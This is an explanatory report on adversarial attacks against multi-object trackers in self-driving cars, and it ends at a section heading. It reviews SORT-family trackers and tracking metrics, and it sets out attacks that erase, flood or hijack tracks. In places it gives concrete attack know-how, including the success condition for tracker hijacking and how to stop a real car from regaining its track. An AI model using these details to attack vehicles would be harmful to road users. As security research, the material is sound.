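# Adversarial attacks on object tracking in autonomous driving and drones

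## How a tracker turns camera frames into moving objects

Adversarial attacks on object tracking are deliberate manipulations that make a camera-based system lose an object, misplace it or mistake it for another. An attacker can alter the image, for instance with a printed pattern on the back of a car, or just move in front of the camera in a way that the tracking software handles badly. The systems at risk include self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and drones that follow a person or a vehicle. Most early work on fooling the cameras of self-driving cars targeted the object detector, the neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects in a single frame. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, presented what they describe as the first attack on the complete chain of detection and multi-object tracking.

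A car cannot drive on single frames, because a box shows only where another car is in the current frame, not whether it is braking or whether it is the same car that filled a neighbouring box a thirtieth of a second ago. Tracking software supplies this information by keeping a track for each object, which is a running estimate of its position, size and velocity with an identity number. In Baidu's driving system Apollo, the tracks feed a module that predicts where each object will go, and planning and control use those predictions (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025, *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*). An error in a track can therefore affect steering and braking.

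In this report, a track is the record of a single object, and the tracker is the whole algorithm that creates, updates and deletes tracks. Many papers instead use "tracker" for the record of a single object.

### One object or many, one network or two steps

Single-object tracking (SOT) follows one object marked in the first frame, usually by searching each new frame for whatever best matches a stored picture of it. Multi-object tracking (MOT) follows every object of interest at once and has to keep their identities distinct. Surveillance and driving systems mostly need MOT.

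Some MOT trackers train one network both to detect objects and to produce the information that links them across frames, which saves computation. FairMOT, a pedestrian tracker that several papers attack, works this way. Others use tracking-by-detection, in which a detector finds the boxes and a separate step, called association, assigns each box to a track. Wang and colleagues report that autonomous systems more commonly use tracking-by-detection, and most published attacks target it. Association is largely classical mathematics, so one can work out by hand how a false box will affect it.

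### One car through the loop

The simplest tracker of this kind is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues built from two old algorithms and an off-the-shelf detector in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). Nearly every tracker in this field descends from it. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives SORT's loop in pseudocode: detect objects, predict where existing tracks will be, match the detections to the predictions, update the matched tracks, age the unmatched ones and delete those that are too old, then start new tracks from the unmatched boxes.

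Take a camera that runs at 30 frames a second and a car whose box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high. The box centre lies 600 pixels across and 400 down, and it drifts to the right by 4 pixels a frame. SORT stores the car as seven numbers:

$$\mathbf{x} = [u, v, s, r, \dot u, \dot v, \dot s]^\top$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the coordinates of the box's centre, $s$ is its area and $r$ is its aspect ratio, which SORT treats as constant. The dotted quantities are rates of change per frame. For this car the state is $[600, 400, 8000, 1.25, 4, 0, 0]$.

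**Prediction.** Before the tracker looks at the new boxes, a Kalman filter moves each track forward on the assumption that its velocity has not changed. The centre of the car goes from 600 to 604. The filter also carries a covariance matrix $P$, which records how uncertain each of the seven numbers is and how their errors hang together. In matrix form the step is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = F\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \qquad P' = FPF^\top + Q,$$

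where $F$ adds velocity to position and $Q$ is an allowance for the ways in which real objects depart from constant velocity. Uncertainty about the velocity leaks into the position at every prediction, so a track that receives no corrections becomes steadily vaguer.

**Cost.** The detector now returns its boxes, and the tracker compares each with each predicted box. SORT's measure is intersection over union:

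$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For two boxes of equal size and width $w$, with one shifted sideways by $d$ pixels, IoU is $(w-d)/(w+d)$. If the new box is 100 pixels wide and lands at 606 instead of the predicted 604, the IoU is 98/102, or about 0.96.

A tracker rejects a pairing of predicted and detected boxes if their overlap is below some minimum. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Observation-Centric SORT*, use 0.3, which lets a box 100 pixels wide sit almost 54 pixels to the side of the prediction and still count as the same car. The margin has to be generous because the overlap between one frame and the next shrinks, sometimes to nothing, when objects move fast or the frame rate is low. Cao and colleagues blame this shrinking overlap for their tracker's weaker results on cars in KITTI,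 a driving dataset filmed at 10 frames a second.

When several cars are in view, matching tracks to new boxes by taking the best pair first can go wrong. Suppose two tracks have predicted centres at 0 and 30 pixels on the same row, and the new boxes, all 100 pixels wide, are centred at 20 and 50. The track at 30 and the box at 20 overlap most, with an IoU of 0.82. Pairing them leaves the track at 0 with the box at 50, which have an IoU of only 0.33, for a total of 1.15. The other pairing gives two IoUs of 0.67, for a total of 1.33. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, so it chooses the second pairing, which is the sensible one here because both cars moved 20 pixels to the right. Since each car's match also depends on all the other boxes and predictions, an attacker can change it without altering that car's own box.

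**Update.** Once a box has its track, the filter has to settle between two opinions about where the car is. Along one coordinate, the rule is

$$\hat u = \hat u' + k\,(z - \hat u'), \qquad k = \frac{p}{p + \sigma^2},$$

where $z$ is the position of the detected box, $p$ is the variance of the prediction and $\sigma^2$ is the measurement noise, the designer's estimate of how much the detector's boxes scatter. (Papers usually write $R$ for the measurement noise. That letter has another job below.) Now let a box arrive at 624, 20 pixels from the prediction, and let $p = 1$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ the gain $k$ is 0.8 and the estimate jumps to 620. With $\sigma^2 = 9$ the gain is 0.1 and the estimate creeps to 606.

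The same box also corrects the velocity, through the part of $P$ that links errors in position with errors in velocity. If that covariance is 0.5, the velocity goes from 4 to 12 pixels per frame under the low noise setting, and from 4 to 5 under the high one. A single displaced box can therefore triple a car's apparent speed or raise it by only a quarter, depending on the noise setting an engineer chose. Jia and colleagues report that this setting usually ranges from 0.01 to 10 in practice, and that developers often tune it to how well the detector performs. Developers with a good detector therefore have reason to set the noise low, which gives a false box more influence on the track.

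When a lorry hides the car, the detector returns no box to correct the prediction with, so the track coasts, meaning that SORT adopts each prediction as the new estimate. Cao and colleagues show that if the position estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$ pixels, the velocity computed from two successive positions has a variance of $2\sigma_u^2$. After $T$ frames without a box, the position error has a variance of $2T^2\sigma_u^2$, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to time. They say that a one-pixel error can become a shift as large as the object over a ten-frame occlusion, and give the example of pedestrians about 50 pixels wide. That seems a little strong, because their formula gives a standard deviation of 14 pixels after ten frames, so a shift of 50 would be rare. They are right that the error can grow to the size of the object, though, since the same formula gives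 85 pixels after two seconds at 30 frames per second.

Detectors sometimes report objects that aren't there and miss objects that are, so trackers use two thresholds to decide when to create and delete tracks. The hit count $H$ is the number of consecutive frames in which an object must be detected before it gets a confirmed track. The reserved age $R$ is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a track that has no matching box. Jia and colleagues take their values from an earlier tracking paper, which recommends setting $H$ to 0.2 times the frame rate and $R$ to 2 times the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, $H = 6$ and $R = 60$.

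In the example, the detector first finds the car in frame 1, and the tracker opens a provisional track with a velocity of zero and a large uncertainty in that value. The tracker doesn't report the car to the rest of the driving system until frame 6, after a fifth of a second. When the lorry later hides the car, the track keeps moving right at 4 pixels a frame for up to 60 frames (two seconds), covering at most 240 pixels. If the car reappears within that time and close enough to the predicted position, it gets its old track back. If it reappears too far away, its box matches no track and the six-frame wait begins again, while the old track keeps predicting a car where there is none.

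Recommendations for these numbers vary. The original SORT deletes a track after a single missed frame because Bewley and colleagues considered constant velocity a poor predictor over longer gaps. Most later trackers keep a lost track for 30 frames. Even without an attack, a high $H$ delays the recognition of real cars, and a high $R$ keeps many tracks for objects that have gone. The comparison of tracker designs later in this report covers the effects on security.

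### How the named trackers differ

Six trackers recur in the attack literature. SORT consists only of the loop described above. It ignores appearance, which makes it fast (260 frames a second on one processor core in 2016) but prone to giving an object a new identity after an interruption.

DeepSORT, introduced by Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017) in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, also uses appearance to match boxes to tracks. A second network turns each detected box into 128 numbers, called re-identification features, and the tracker compares these with the last 100 sets stored for each track. It still uses the Kalman filter to rule out matches too far from the predicted position. Because this distance is measured in standard deviations, boxes appear closer to a track whose position is more uncertain, so a long-lost track could be matched to a box ahead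 of a recently seen one. DeepSORT therefore matches recently seen tracks first. On the MOT16 pedestrian benchmark, identity switches fell from 1,423 with SORT to 781 with DeepSORT, a drop of about 45%. False positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues attribute these mostly to sporadic detections on static scenery, which a tracker that keeps lost tracks longer more readily joins into stable tracks.

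Most trackers discard boxes below some confidence score, often 0.5 or 0.6. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) matches high-confidence boxes to tracks first, then uses overlap alone to match low-confidence boxes to the remaining tracks. It keeps the low-confidence boxes because a half-hidden car tends to produce one in the right place, but it does not use them to start new tracks.

OC-SORT, a tracker by Cao and colleagues, corrects the drift that builds up during coasting. When a lost object returns, it draws a straight line between the last box before the gap and the first box after it, then reruns the filter along that line to correct the velocity estimate. It also gives extra weight to matches that continue a track's direction of travel, and tries to match leftover tracks again using their last detected positions. On DanceTrack, a dataset of dancers who look alike and move erratically,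 it scored 54.6 on the HOTA measure (explained below), against 47.9 for SORT.

*BoT-SORT* (Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky, 2022) corrects for the camera's own movement. It estimates from the background how the view has shifted between two frames and moves all predictions accordingly. It also tracks the width and height of the box directly. The version with appearance features scores each pair of track and detected box by overlap or appearance, whichever is better, provided that the two boxes are near each other. In the paper's tests, the camera correction improved results more than the appearance features did.

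*StrongSORT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) updates DeepSORT with a stronger detector, a stronger appearance network and its own camera correction, but does not claim to be a new algorithm. It also multiplies the measurement noise by $1 - c$, where $c$ is the detector's confidence in the box. This change bears directly on attacks, because it is sound only as long as high-confidence boxes are accurate. In the example above, with a preset noise of 9, the stray box moved the car by 2 pixels. At a confidence of 0.9, the noise drops to 0.9 and the same box moves the car by more than 10 pixels.

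All six were tuned largely on videos of pedestrians, and their rankings do not necessarily carry over to driving. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap and appearance worked about equally well for the first round of matching on MOT17, another pedestrian benchmark, but that appearance worked much better on BDD100K, a set of driving videos with large camera motion and few annotated frames per second.

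### How researchers score a tracker

Three metrics appear throughout, and they can give very different accounts of the same failure. The oldest is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), from Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*. It adds up the missed objects (FN), the false boxes (FP) and the identity switches (IDSW) over all frames and divides by the number of true boxes (GT):

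$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}}$$

IDF1 looks at identity over the whole video. As *MOTChallenge* (2020), the paper behind the main pedestrian benchmarks, explains, the evaluator first pairs each real object with the one track that overlaps it longest, and only boxes within those pairs count as correct (IDTP). Everything else is a false positive or a false negative of identity:

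$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP} + \text{IDFP} + \text{IDFN}}$$

Higher order tracking accuracy, the subject of *HOTA* (2020), is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems, writes it as

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c} A(c)}{|\text{TP}| + |\text{FN}| + |\text{FP}|}}$$

where the sum runs over the correctly detected boxes (TP). For each such box $c$, $A(c)$ compares the track it belongs to with the real object's whole path, and gives the share of the two combined on which they agree. The final figure is an average over 19 values of $\alpha$, the overlap that a box needs in order to count as correct.

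A single car in view for 100 frames is enough to show the differences. In each row of this table, whenever the tracker places a box on the car, the box is exact.

| What goes wrong | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker misses the car in 20 frames and keeps its identity | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| The car's identity number changes halfway through | 99% | 50% | 71% |
| The tracker reports 8 false objects in every frame | −700% | 20% | 33% |

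In the last row there are 800 false boxes against 100 true ones, so MOTA is 1 − 8. MOTA cannot exceed 100% but has no lower limit, as the documentation of the tracking library Stone Soup, *CLEAR MOT Metrics*, also notes. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) flooded the detector YOLOv3 with small false boxes in a driving simulator and recorded a MOTA of −772.60% in the worst case, or about 8.7 errors for each true box. HOTA for the same detector fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Both figures indicate serious damage, but the MOTA figure mostly reflects the number of false boxes and does not show that the tracker lost the cars.

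The middle row is the more awkward one for security, because an attack that makes the system confuse a car's identity lowers MOTA by one percentage point, and would lower it far less in a busy street. Studies of attacks on one chosen object therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet the study's own definition of success. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target's box no longer matches any existing track after the attack has stopped. Wang and colleagues require the attacker's identity number to pass to a chosen second object, so the same success rate in two papers may measure very different things.

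### Kinds of attacker

A digital attacker changes pixels after the camera has recorded them, which requires access to the video feed. A physical attacker changes the scene by using a printed or displayed pattern (an adversarial patch), using a projector, or walking or driving along a chosen path. Physical patterns are much harder to get right because they have to work despite the camera's limits and changes in distance, viewing angle and light. Many results in this field are digital, including those of Jia and colleagues, who worked on recorded driving video and left printed patches for future work.

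The second distinction is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target model fully, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about it. The target model can be the detector or the tracker, so these terms mean different things in different papers. Jia and colleagues compute their patch from the detector's inner workings and also need the tracker's predictions to decide where to put the false box. The white-box attacker of Wang and colleagues knows the tracking algorithm and does not attack the detector. Their black-box attacker plans a path against SORT and relies on other trackers having the same weaknesses, a method known as transfer.

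Digital attacks also differ in how much computation each frame takes. An attacker can compute a new perturbation (a faint pattern added to the image) for every frame, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame at 30 frames a second, or prepare one universal perturbation in advance and add it to all frames. Wu and colleagues tried both, training the universal pattern on one of their seven simulated maps. The universal pattern was generally weaker but still lowered MOTA substantially.

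When attackers use movement rather than altered pixels, their capability depends on how precisely they can move. Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers that can calculate a path in real time and follow it exactly, such as a robot or another autonomous vehicle, from pedestrians and human drivers, who can only manoeuvre roughly by feel.

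## Whether fooling the detector is enough

A car's track continues even when the detector produces no boxes for it, so an attacker who hides the car from the detector has not necessarily hidden it from the driving system. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Jia and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attack which only erases boxes needs a success rate of over 98%, far higher than any known attack achieved at the time. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2026 that "perturbing the object detector alone is sufficient to compromise the tracking system". Both claims can be largely right because they are based on very different attacks.

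### The argument for a 98% threshold

Jia and colleagues start from the reserved age $R$, the number of frames for which a track survives without a matching box. If the detector finds the object again in that time, the tracker matches the new box to the old track and resets the count of missed frames to zero. An attacker who only erases boxes must therefore succeed in $R$ consecutive frames, which takes two seconds at 30 frames a second with $R = 60$.

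They then convert the 60 frames into a success rate. An attack that fails once in every 60 frames succeeds 98.3% of the time (59/60) but never deletes the track, so they say an attack has to exceed that rate. The best road test they cite, which used stickers and a car driving at a steady 30 km/h, reached 72%.

The requirement of 60 frames in a row follows from the premises, but the paper slightly misinterprets the 98.3%, which is the success rate above which an attack is certain to delete the track eventually. An attack that succeeds in more than 59/60 of the frames in a long video must at some point succeed 60 times in a row, however its failures are distributed. Attacks with lower rates can still delete the track. One that works for three seconds and then fails for three seconds has a rate of only 50%, yet it deletes a 60-frame track every time. The 2019 preprint says that erasure has to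 fool $R$ consecutive frames "to guarantee success". Jia and colleagues dropped those words from the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, although the qualification was correct.

### What a given success rate achieves

Suppose that each frame is an independent trial in which the attack succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of success in all of the next $R$ frames is $p^R$. If the attack can go on indefinitely, the average wait until it completes a run of $R$ successes is

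$$\frac{p^{-R} - 1}{1 - p}$$

frames. The table applies both formulas at 30 frames a second, for $R = 60$ and for $R = 5$, the other value that Jia and colleagues tested.

| Success rate per frame | All of the next 60 frames | Average wait for 60 in a row | All of the next 5 frames | Average wait for 5 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 in 360 million | 500 days | 19% | 0.5 s |
| 90% | 0.2% | 3 minutes | 59% | 0.2 s |
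| 98.3% | 36% | 3.5 s | 92% | 0.2 s |
| 99.9% | 94% | 2.1 s | 99.5% | 0.2 s |

A rate of 98.3% is too low for an attacker with only two seconds, because it gives about a one in three chance of success. A 95% chance requires a rate of about 99.9%. But 98.3% is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, for example from a car that stays in front of the victim. At $R = 60$, the 72% achieved in the best road test is far too low for either attacker.

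At $R = 5$, the same 72% would be enough to delete a track about every half second. The strength of the argument therefore depends on $R$, which varies between systems. Jia and colleagues weaken their own headline figure when they note that real deployments usually use smaller values of $R$ and $H$ than the recommended 60 and 6, citing Apollo and Autoware, an open-source driving system.

The argument also assumes that the object already has a track. A patch on a parked car may be in place before the car enters the victim's camera view, and then the attacker only has to stop a track from forming. This is easier when a new track needs many detections in a row. With $H = 6$ and independent frames, an attack that succeeds in 72% of frames would delay the track by about a minute and a half on average, and one that succeeds in half of them would delay it by four seconds. With $H = 2$, the 72% attack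 would delay it by only half a second. Raising $H$ therefore makes it easier to prevent tracks, whereas attackers who want to delete existing ones benefit from a low $R$.

### Why failures come in runs

Real detectors do not fail independently from frame to frame. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that modern detectors miss or misclassify objects for several frames in succession even without an attack. Whether a printed pattern works depends on distance, viewing angle and light, which hardly change between frames a thirtieth of a second apart. Long runs of attack success and long runs of failure are therefore both more likely than in the table for the same average success rate.

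Where the runs fall matters a great deal. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier studies, filmed them from a roadside approach and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. These are their results for the older detector YOLOv2 and the pattern that scored best overall:

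| Distance | Plain sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 71.2% for this attack, the average miss rate over nine distance bands (the last row covers four of them). The same average for the plain sign is 66%. Most of the apparent success comes from distances at which YOLOv2 cannot detect any stop sign, and between 10 and 20 metres it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. I would not read much into that last difference, but the example shows that you can tell little about an attack's effect on a track from an average rate.

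Wang, Luo and colleagues then used the measured rates in a driving simulator, dropping detections of the sign at random at the rate for each distance. A Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. In ten runs at each speed, none of the five attacks they tested made the car cross the stop line. The system was always tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 miles an hour that distance is about 15 metres, and under one of the attacks, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Dropping detections at random breaks up any long runs of misses within a distance band, so the simulation probably makes the tracker look somewhat more reliable than it is.

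The same study also shows that erasure can work against a system that uses a tracker. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the sizes at which a camera sees the sign and the distances at which the car has to brake. The attacks still only hid the sign, but the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that erasing boxes is not enough, and it suggests that the timing of the failures matters more than their average rate.

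### Why erasure sometimes worked before the track expired

For a baseline erasure attack, Jia and colleagues reproduced a 2018 patch attack that three of them had helped develop and had tested on real cars. They ran it on 20 clips that suited their scenarios, chosen from 100 random clips in the BDD100K driving videos. Ten showed a parked car and ten showed a car moving ahead. When the attack fooled the detector for fewer than $R$ frames, it still succeeded in up to about 25% of cases. Their own method, which adds a false box to drag the track away, succeeded in nearly 100% of cases with three frames.

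By their argument, the baseline should have scored zero. It did better because a returning box renews a track only if it lands close enough to the prediction. While the boxes are missing, the track keeps its old velocity, so if the victim's car changes heading, the track does not predict the resulting shift in the image. For example, with a minimum IoU of 0.3, the prediction for a box 100 pixels wide can be off by almost 54 pixels and still match. If the car starts to turn just after the attack begins, and the turn shifts the image sideways by 6 pixels a frame, the prediction is off by 60 pixels after ten frames and the match fails. For a camera that covers 60 degrees with 1,280 pixels, this is a turn of about 9 degrees a second, which is not unusual on a bend.

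These successes are less serious than a deletion, because they only mean that the returning box no longer matched a track. The detector picks up the car again, so with $H = 6$ the car gets a new track after a fifth of a second, while the old track continues as a ghost. The attacker also cannot choose when the victim turns. The 25% rate comes from only five of 20 clips, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

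### Flooding the scene with false boxes

Wu and colleagues set out to learn whether the classical parts of a tracker, such as the Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm, can soften an attack on the detector. They generated driving videos on seven maps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and combined YOLOv3 and its successor YOLOv4 with SORT, DeepSORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT. Their attacker can change every pixel of every frame by a small amount, and chooses the changes to increase

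$$L = \frac{\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i \left[\sigma(w_i)\,\sigma(h_i)\right]^2}$$

The sums run over all the detector's candidate boxes. For each box, $c_i$ is the confidence, $p_i$ the class probability, and $w_i$ and $h_i$ the width and height, while $\sigma$ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1. $L$ grows as the boxes become more confident and smaller, and halving every squeezed width and height makes it sixteen times larger. Small boxes help the attacker because a detector normally discards any box that heavily overlaps a more confident one, and tiny boxes seldom overlap.

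In the main experiment, the attack ran for 300 consecutive frames on each map and improved the perturbation by one step per frame. False boxes were rare at the start, so the first frames did little harm to the tracking. Over the whole run, HOTA with YOLOv3 was 15–17% instead of 53–56%, and the worst MOTA was −772.60%, as reported earlier. YOLOv4 was more robust, with HOTA falling to 25.06–26.86%, and it produced fewer but larger false boxes. None of the four trackers corrected for the detector's errors, and the choice of detector made much more difference than the choice of tracker.

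Wu and colleagues based their universal perturbation on the training map that generalised best to the others, so the results may overstate what an arbitrary map would give. The perturbation mostly made YOLOv3 report birds and YOLOv4 report chairs. They concede that the attack is less effective against driving systems, which mainly track vehicles and often filter out such boxes. They suggest targeting particular classes instead, but give no scores for that or for a tracker with the filter switched on. This is a serious gap for a real car, because its planner will not brake for false detections that have been filtered out.

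### How far the results conflict

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both attacks work entirely through the detector. In the false-box method of Jia and colleagues, the patch changes the boxes and the tracker then processes them as usual. "Fooling detection alone" in their title means erasing boxes without regard to what the tracker will do next. Neither paper shows that an attacker has to interfere with the tracking software.

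Jia and colleagues measure damage by whether one chosen car loses its track, whereas Wu and colleagues score everything in the scene, including false boxes. If the tracker still followed every car as well as before, with a HOTA of 55%, and the attack only added 8.7 false boxes for each real one, which is roughly what a MOTA of −772.60% implies, the HOTA formula would give a score of about 18%. That is close to the 15–17% that Wu and colleagues report. Since −772.60% is their worst case, the attack typically added fewer false boxes, and some of the drop may well come from lost cars, but the scores alone cannot show that.

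In *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, a benchmark from Armory, a software testbed for adversarial attacks, an adversarial patch lowered the tracking score HOTA from 0.55 to 0.32 on 20 simulated test videos. The detection part of the score fell from 0.49 to 0.18, but the association part fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, which means the tracker mostly kept the right identities on the objects it still detected.

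Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *F&F Attack*, come closest to settling the matter, because they compared erasing and flooding on the same trackers and left the attacked frames out of the scoring. Their measure is the share of tracked pedestrians whose identity has changed shortly after the attack ends. On the MOT17 videos, with three attacked frames, they found the following:

| What the detector reports during the attack | ByteTrack | SORT |
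|---|---|---|
| No boxes on the targets | 3.45% | 4.02% |
| A dense flood of tiny boxes | 51.21% | 8.48% |
| Four false boxes around each target, and none on it | 85.00% | 78.29% |

Erasing boxes for three frames does almost nothing, as Jia and colleagues predicted. Flooding does lasting harm to ByteTrack but little to SORT, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the minimum overlap each tracker requires, 0.1 for ByteTrack and 0.3 for SORT. A false box of 20 by 16 pixels inside a track of 100 by 80 has an IoU of only 0.04, so neither tracker would match it. A box of 40 by 32 pixels has an IoU of 0.16, which is enough for ByteTrack but not for SORT. The last row shows that an attacker can do lasting damage through the detector alone if the false boxes are large enough and close enough for the tracker to match them. Zhou and colleagues needed full knowledge of the detector for this, but they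 did not use the association step.

Changing every pixel also requires access to the camera feed, whereas anybody can stick a patch on a car. Jha and colleagues describe gaining that access through a device on the cable between the camera and the driving computer, and cite a demonstration on an automotive camera that sent its images without encryption or signatures. An attacker with that access could also freeze or replace the picture. The results of Wu and colleagues therefore show that these trackers do not correct for a thoroughly corrupted feed, but they do not show how the trackers would handle a patch on a bumper.

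All of this evidence, except possibly Armory's, concerns trackers that link boxes from a detector; Armory does not specify its tracker's design. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, argue that detector attacks carry over poorly to newer networks that detect and track in one step. These networks have no Kalman filter to attack, and they combine evidence from many frames, which weakens the effect of disturbing any single frame. But they also carry internal memory from frame to frame, so an error that enters it can persist. With attacks designed for that memory, Bouzidi and colleagues lowered HOTA by up to about 30 points on pedestrian videos.

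## Tracker hijacking with a false bounding box

Erasing a car's box for three frames hardly affects its track, because the track continues along its old course and the returning box matches it again. But if the attacker also makes the detector report a false box slightly to one side of the car, the tracker matches the false box to the car's track and computes a new velocity from it. The track then moves away, and when the real box returns, it is too far from the track to match. Jia and colleagues named this attack tracker hijacking.

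Unlike hiding an object, hijacking keeps the track alive and moves it in a direction the attacker chose. It also takes effect sooner than inventing an object. A false box on an empty stretch of road has to appear in $H$ consecutive frames before the tracker confirms a track for it, but a hijacker takes over a confirmed track, so the false motion reaches the planning software from the first attacked frame. The reserved age $R$, which normally preserves the tracks of real cars through missed detections, then keeps the false track alive after the attack ends.

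### How one false box moves a track

The attacker has to make the real box disappear and a box of similar size appear a little to the side in the same frame. If the real box stayed, it would overlap the predicted position better than the false one, so the Hungarian algorithm would normally match it to the existing track. The false box would only start a provisional track of its own.

Suppose a car is stationary in the image and its box is 100 pixels wide, with its centre at 0. The tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3, so it accepts a box up to 53.8 pixels away. The attacker places the false box at 50, where the IoU is 0.33. For simplicity, the filter here uses fixed gains, so it adds one set fraction of the 50-pixel discrepancy to the position and another to the velocity. In a real Kalman filter, these fractions change from frame to frame.

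| Gains (position, velocity) | Frame | Detector reports | New position | New velocity | Next prediction | IoU with the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 1 | False box at 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | False box at 50 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 0.48 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | Nothing | 35 | 10 | 45 | 0.38 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 3 | Nothing | 45 | 10 | 55 | 0.29 |

With the higher gains, one frame of attack is enough. The next prediction is 60 pixels from the car, the overlap is below 0.3, and the real box cannot match when it returns. With the lower gains, the real box would still match after the first frame and cut the error from 35 pixels to about 20 by the following prediction. The attacker therefore erases the real box for two more frames. The track coasts at its false velocity of 10 pixels a frame until the prediction is 55 pixels off, just outside the permitted range.

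The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let $d$ be the largest shift at which a box still matches, and let $k_p$ and $k_v$ be the gains for position and velocity. If the attacker places one false box at $d$ and then erases the real box until the attack has lasted $m$ frames, the next prediction is off by $(k_p + m k_v)\,d$. The real box fails to match when this exceeds $d$, so the attack works if

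$$k_p + m\,k_v > 1.$$

The distance $d$ cancels out, so a stricter overlap requirement does not prevent hijacking in this simple model. A tracker that accepts false boxes only near the prediction also rejects real boxes at a smaller distance. The stricter requirement does reduce the false velocity, $k_v d$. Raising the minimum IoU from 0.3 to 0.5 shortens $d$ from 54 to 33 pixels, and with the higher gains, the maximum false velocity drops from about 22 to 13 pixels per frame.

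### Choosing the box and computing the patch

Jia and colleagues write the choice of position as a constrained optimisation. For a detected box $b$, its track $\tau$ and a shift $\delta$ in the attacker's chosen direction, they solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; M(b+\delta,\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(b+\delta,\tau) \le M_{\max}, \quad \text{IoU}(b+\delta,\text{patch}) \ge \gamma.$$

$M$ is the cost of matching the shifted box to the track. This cost is usually 1 minus the IoU, in which case $M_{\max}$ is 0.7 in the example above. The attacker maximizes the cost to move the track as far as possible, but has to keep it below $M_{\max}$ or the tracker will not match the false box to the track. The last condition requires the false box to overlap the patch by at least $\gamma$, because a patch affects nearby boxes more easily than distant ones.

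Their algorithm checks, frame by frame, whether the target's real box in a video would still match its track. If so, it finds the best $\delta$, computes a patch for that frame and runs the tracker on the altered image. It stops at the first frame in which the real box no longer matches, which also gives the number of frames the attack needs.

The algorithm computes the patch by adjusting its pixels with gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, $L_1 + \lambda L_2$. Reducing $L_1$ erases the real box by lowering the detector's confidence in it, while reducing $L_2$ raises the confidence of a box with the desired position and size. Jia and colleagues need $L_2$ only in the first attacked frame, because erasing the real box is enough after that, as in the lower-gain example.

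### What happens to the stray track and the real car

Jia and colleagues describe two scenarios. In a move-in attack, the patch is on a car parked at the roadside and the false box shifts towards the middle of the road. To an approaching self-driving car, the parked car then seems to cut in front, and the self-driving car may brake so hard that the car behind hits it. In a move-out attack, the patch is on the back of a car ahead and the false box shifts towards the roadside. The self-driving car's tracks then show the lane as empty when the car ahead is still in it.

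In the higher-gain example, with $R = 60$ and $H = 6$ at 30 frames a second, the stray track keeps moving at 20 pixels a frame. It could cover 1,200 pixels in the two seconds before the tracker deletes it, almost the full width of a 1,280-pixel image. The detector finds the real car again as soon as the attack stops, but the tracker takes a fifth of a second to start a new track for it.

A move-in attack therefore relies on $R$, which keeps the stray track alive, while a move-out attack relies on $H$, which keeps the real car out of the list of tracks. Jia and colleagues warn that the 200 milliseconds of a move-out attack may cause a crash. At 50 km/h a car covers 2.8 metres in that time, so this gap alone would cause a crash only if the victim had almost no braking distance to spare. The attacker could prolong the gap with little effort, though. Because $H$ counts consecutive detections,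 one missed box in every six would stop the real car from getting a new track.

For move-in attacks, the two seconds overstate the danger in this example. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, 20 pixels are 36 centimetres, and the stray track moves sideways at almost 40 km/h. It would cross a 3.5-metre lane in about a third of a second, much faster than a real car changes lanes. With the lower gains, the track moves at half the speed and stays in the lane twice as long. The largest possible shift is therefore best for detaching the track from the car, but a smaller one may be better for making another car brake.

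### The test on twenty clips

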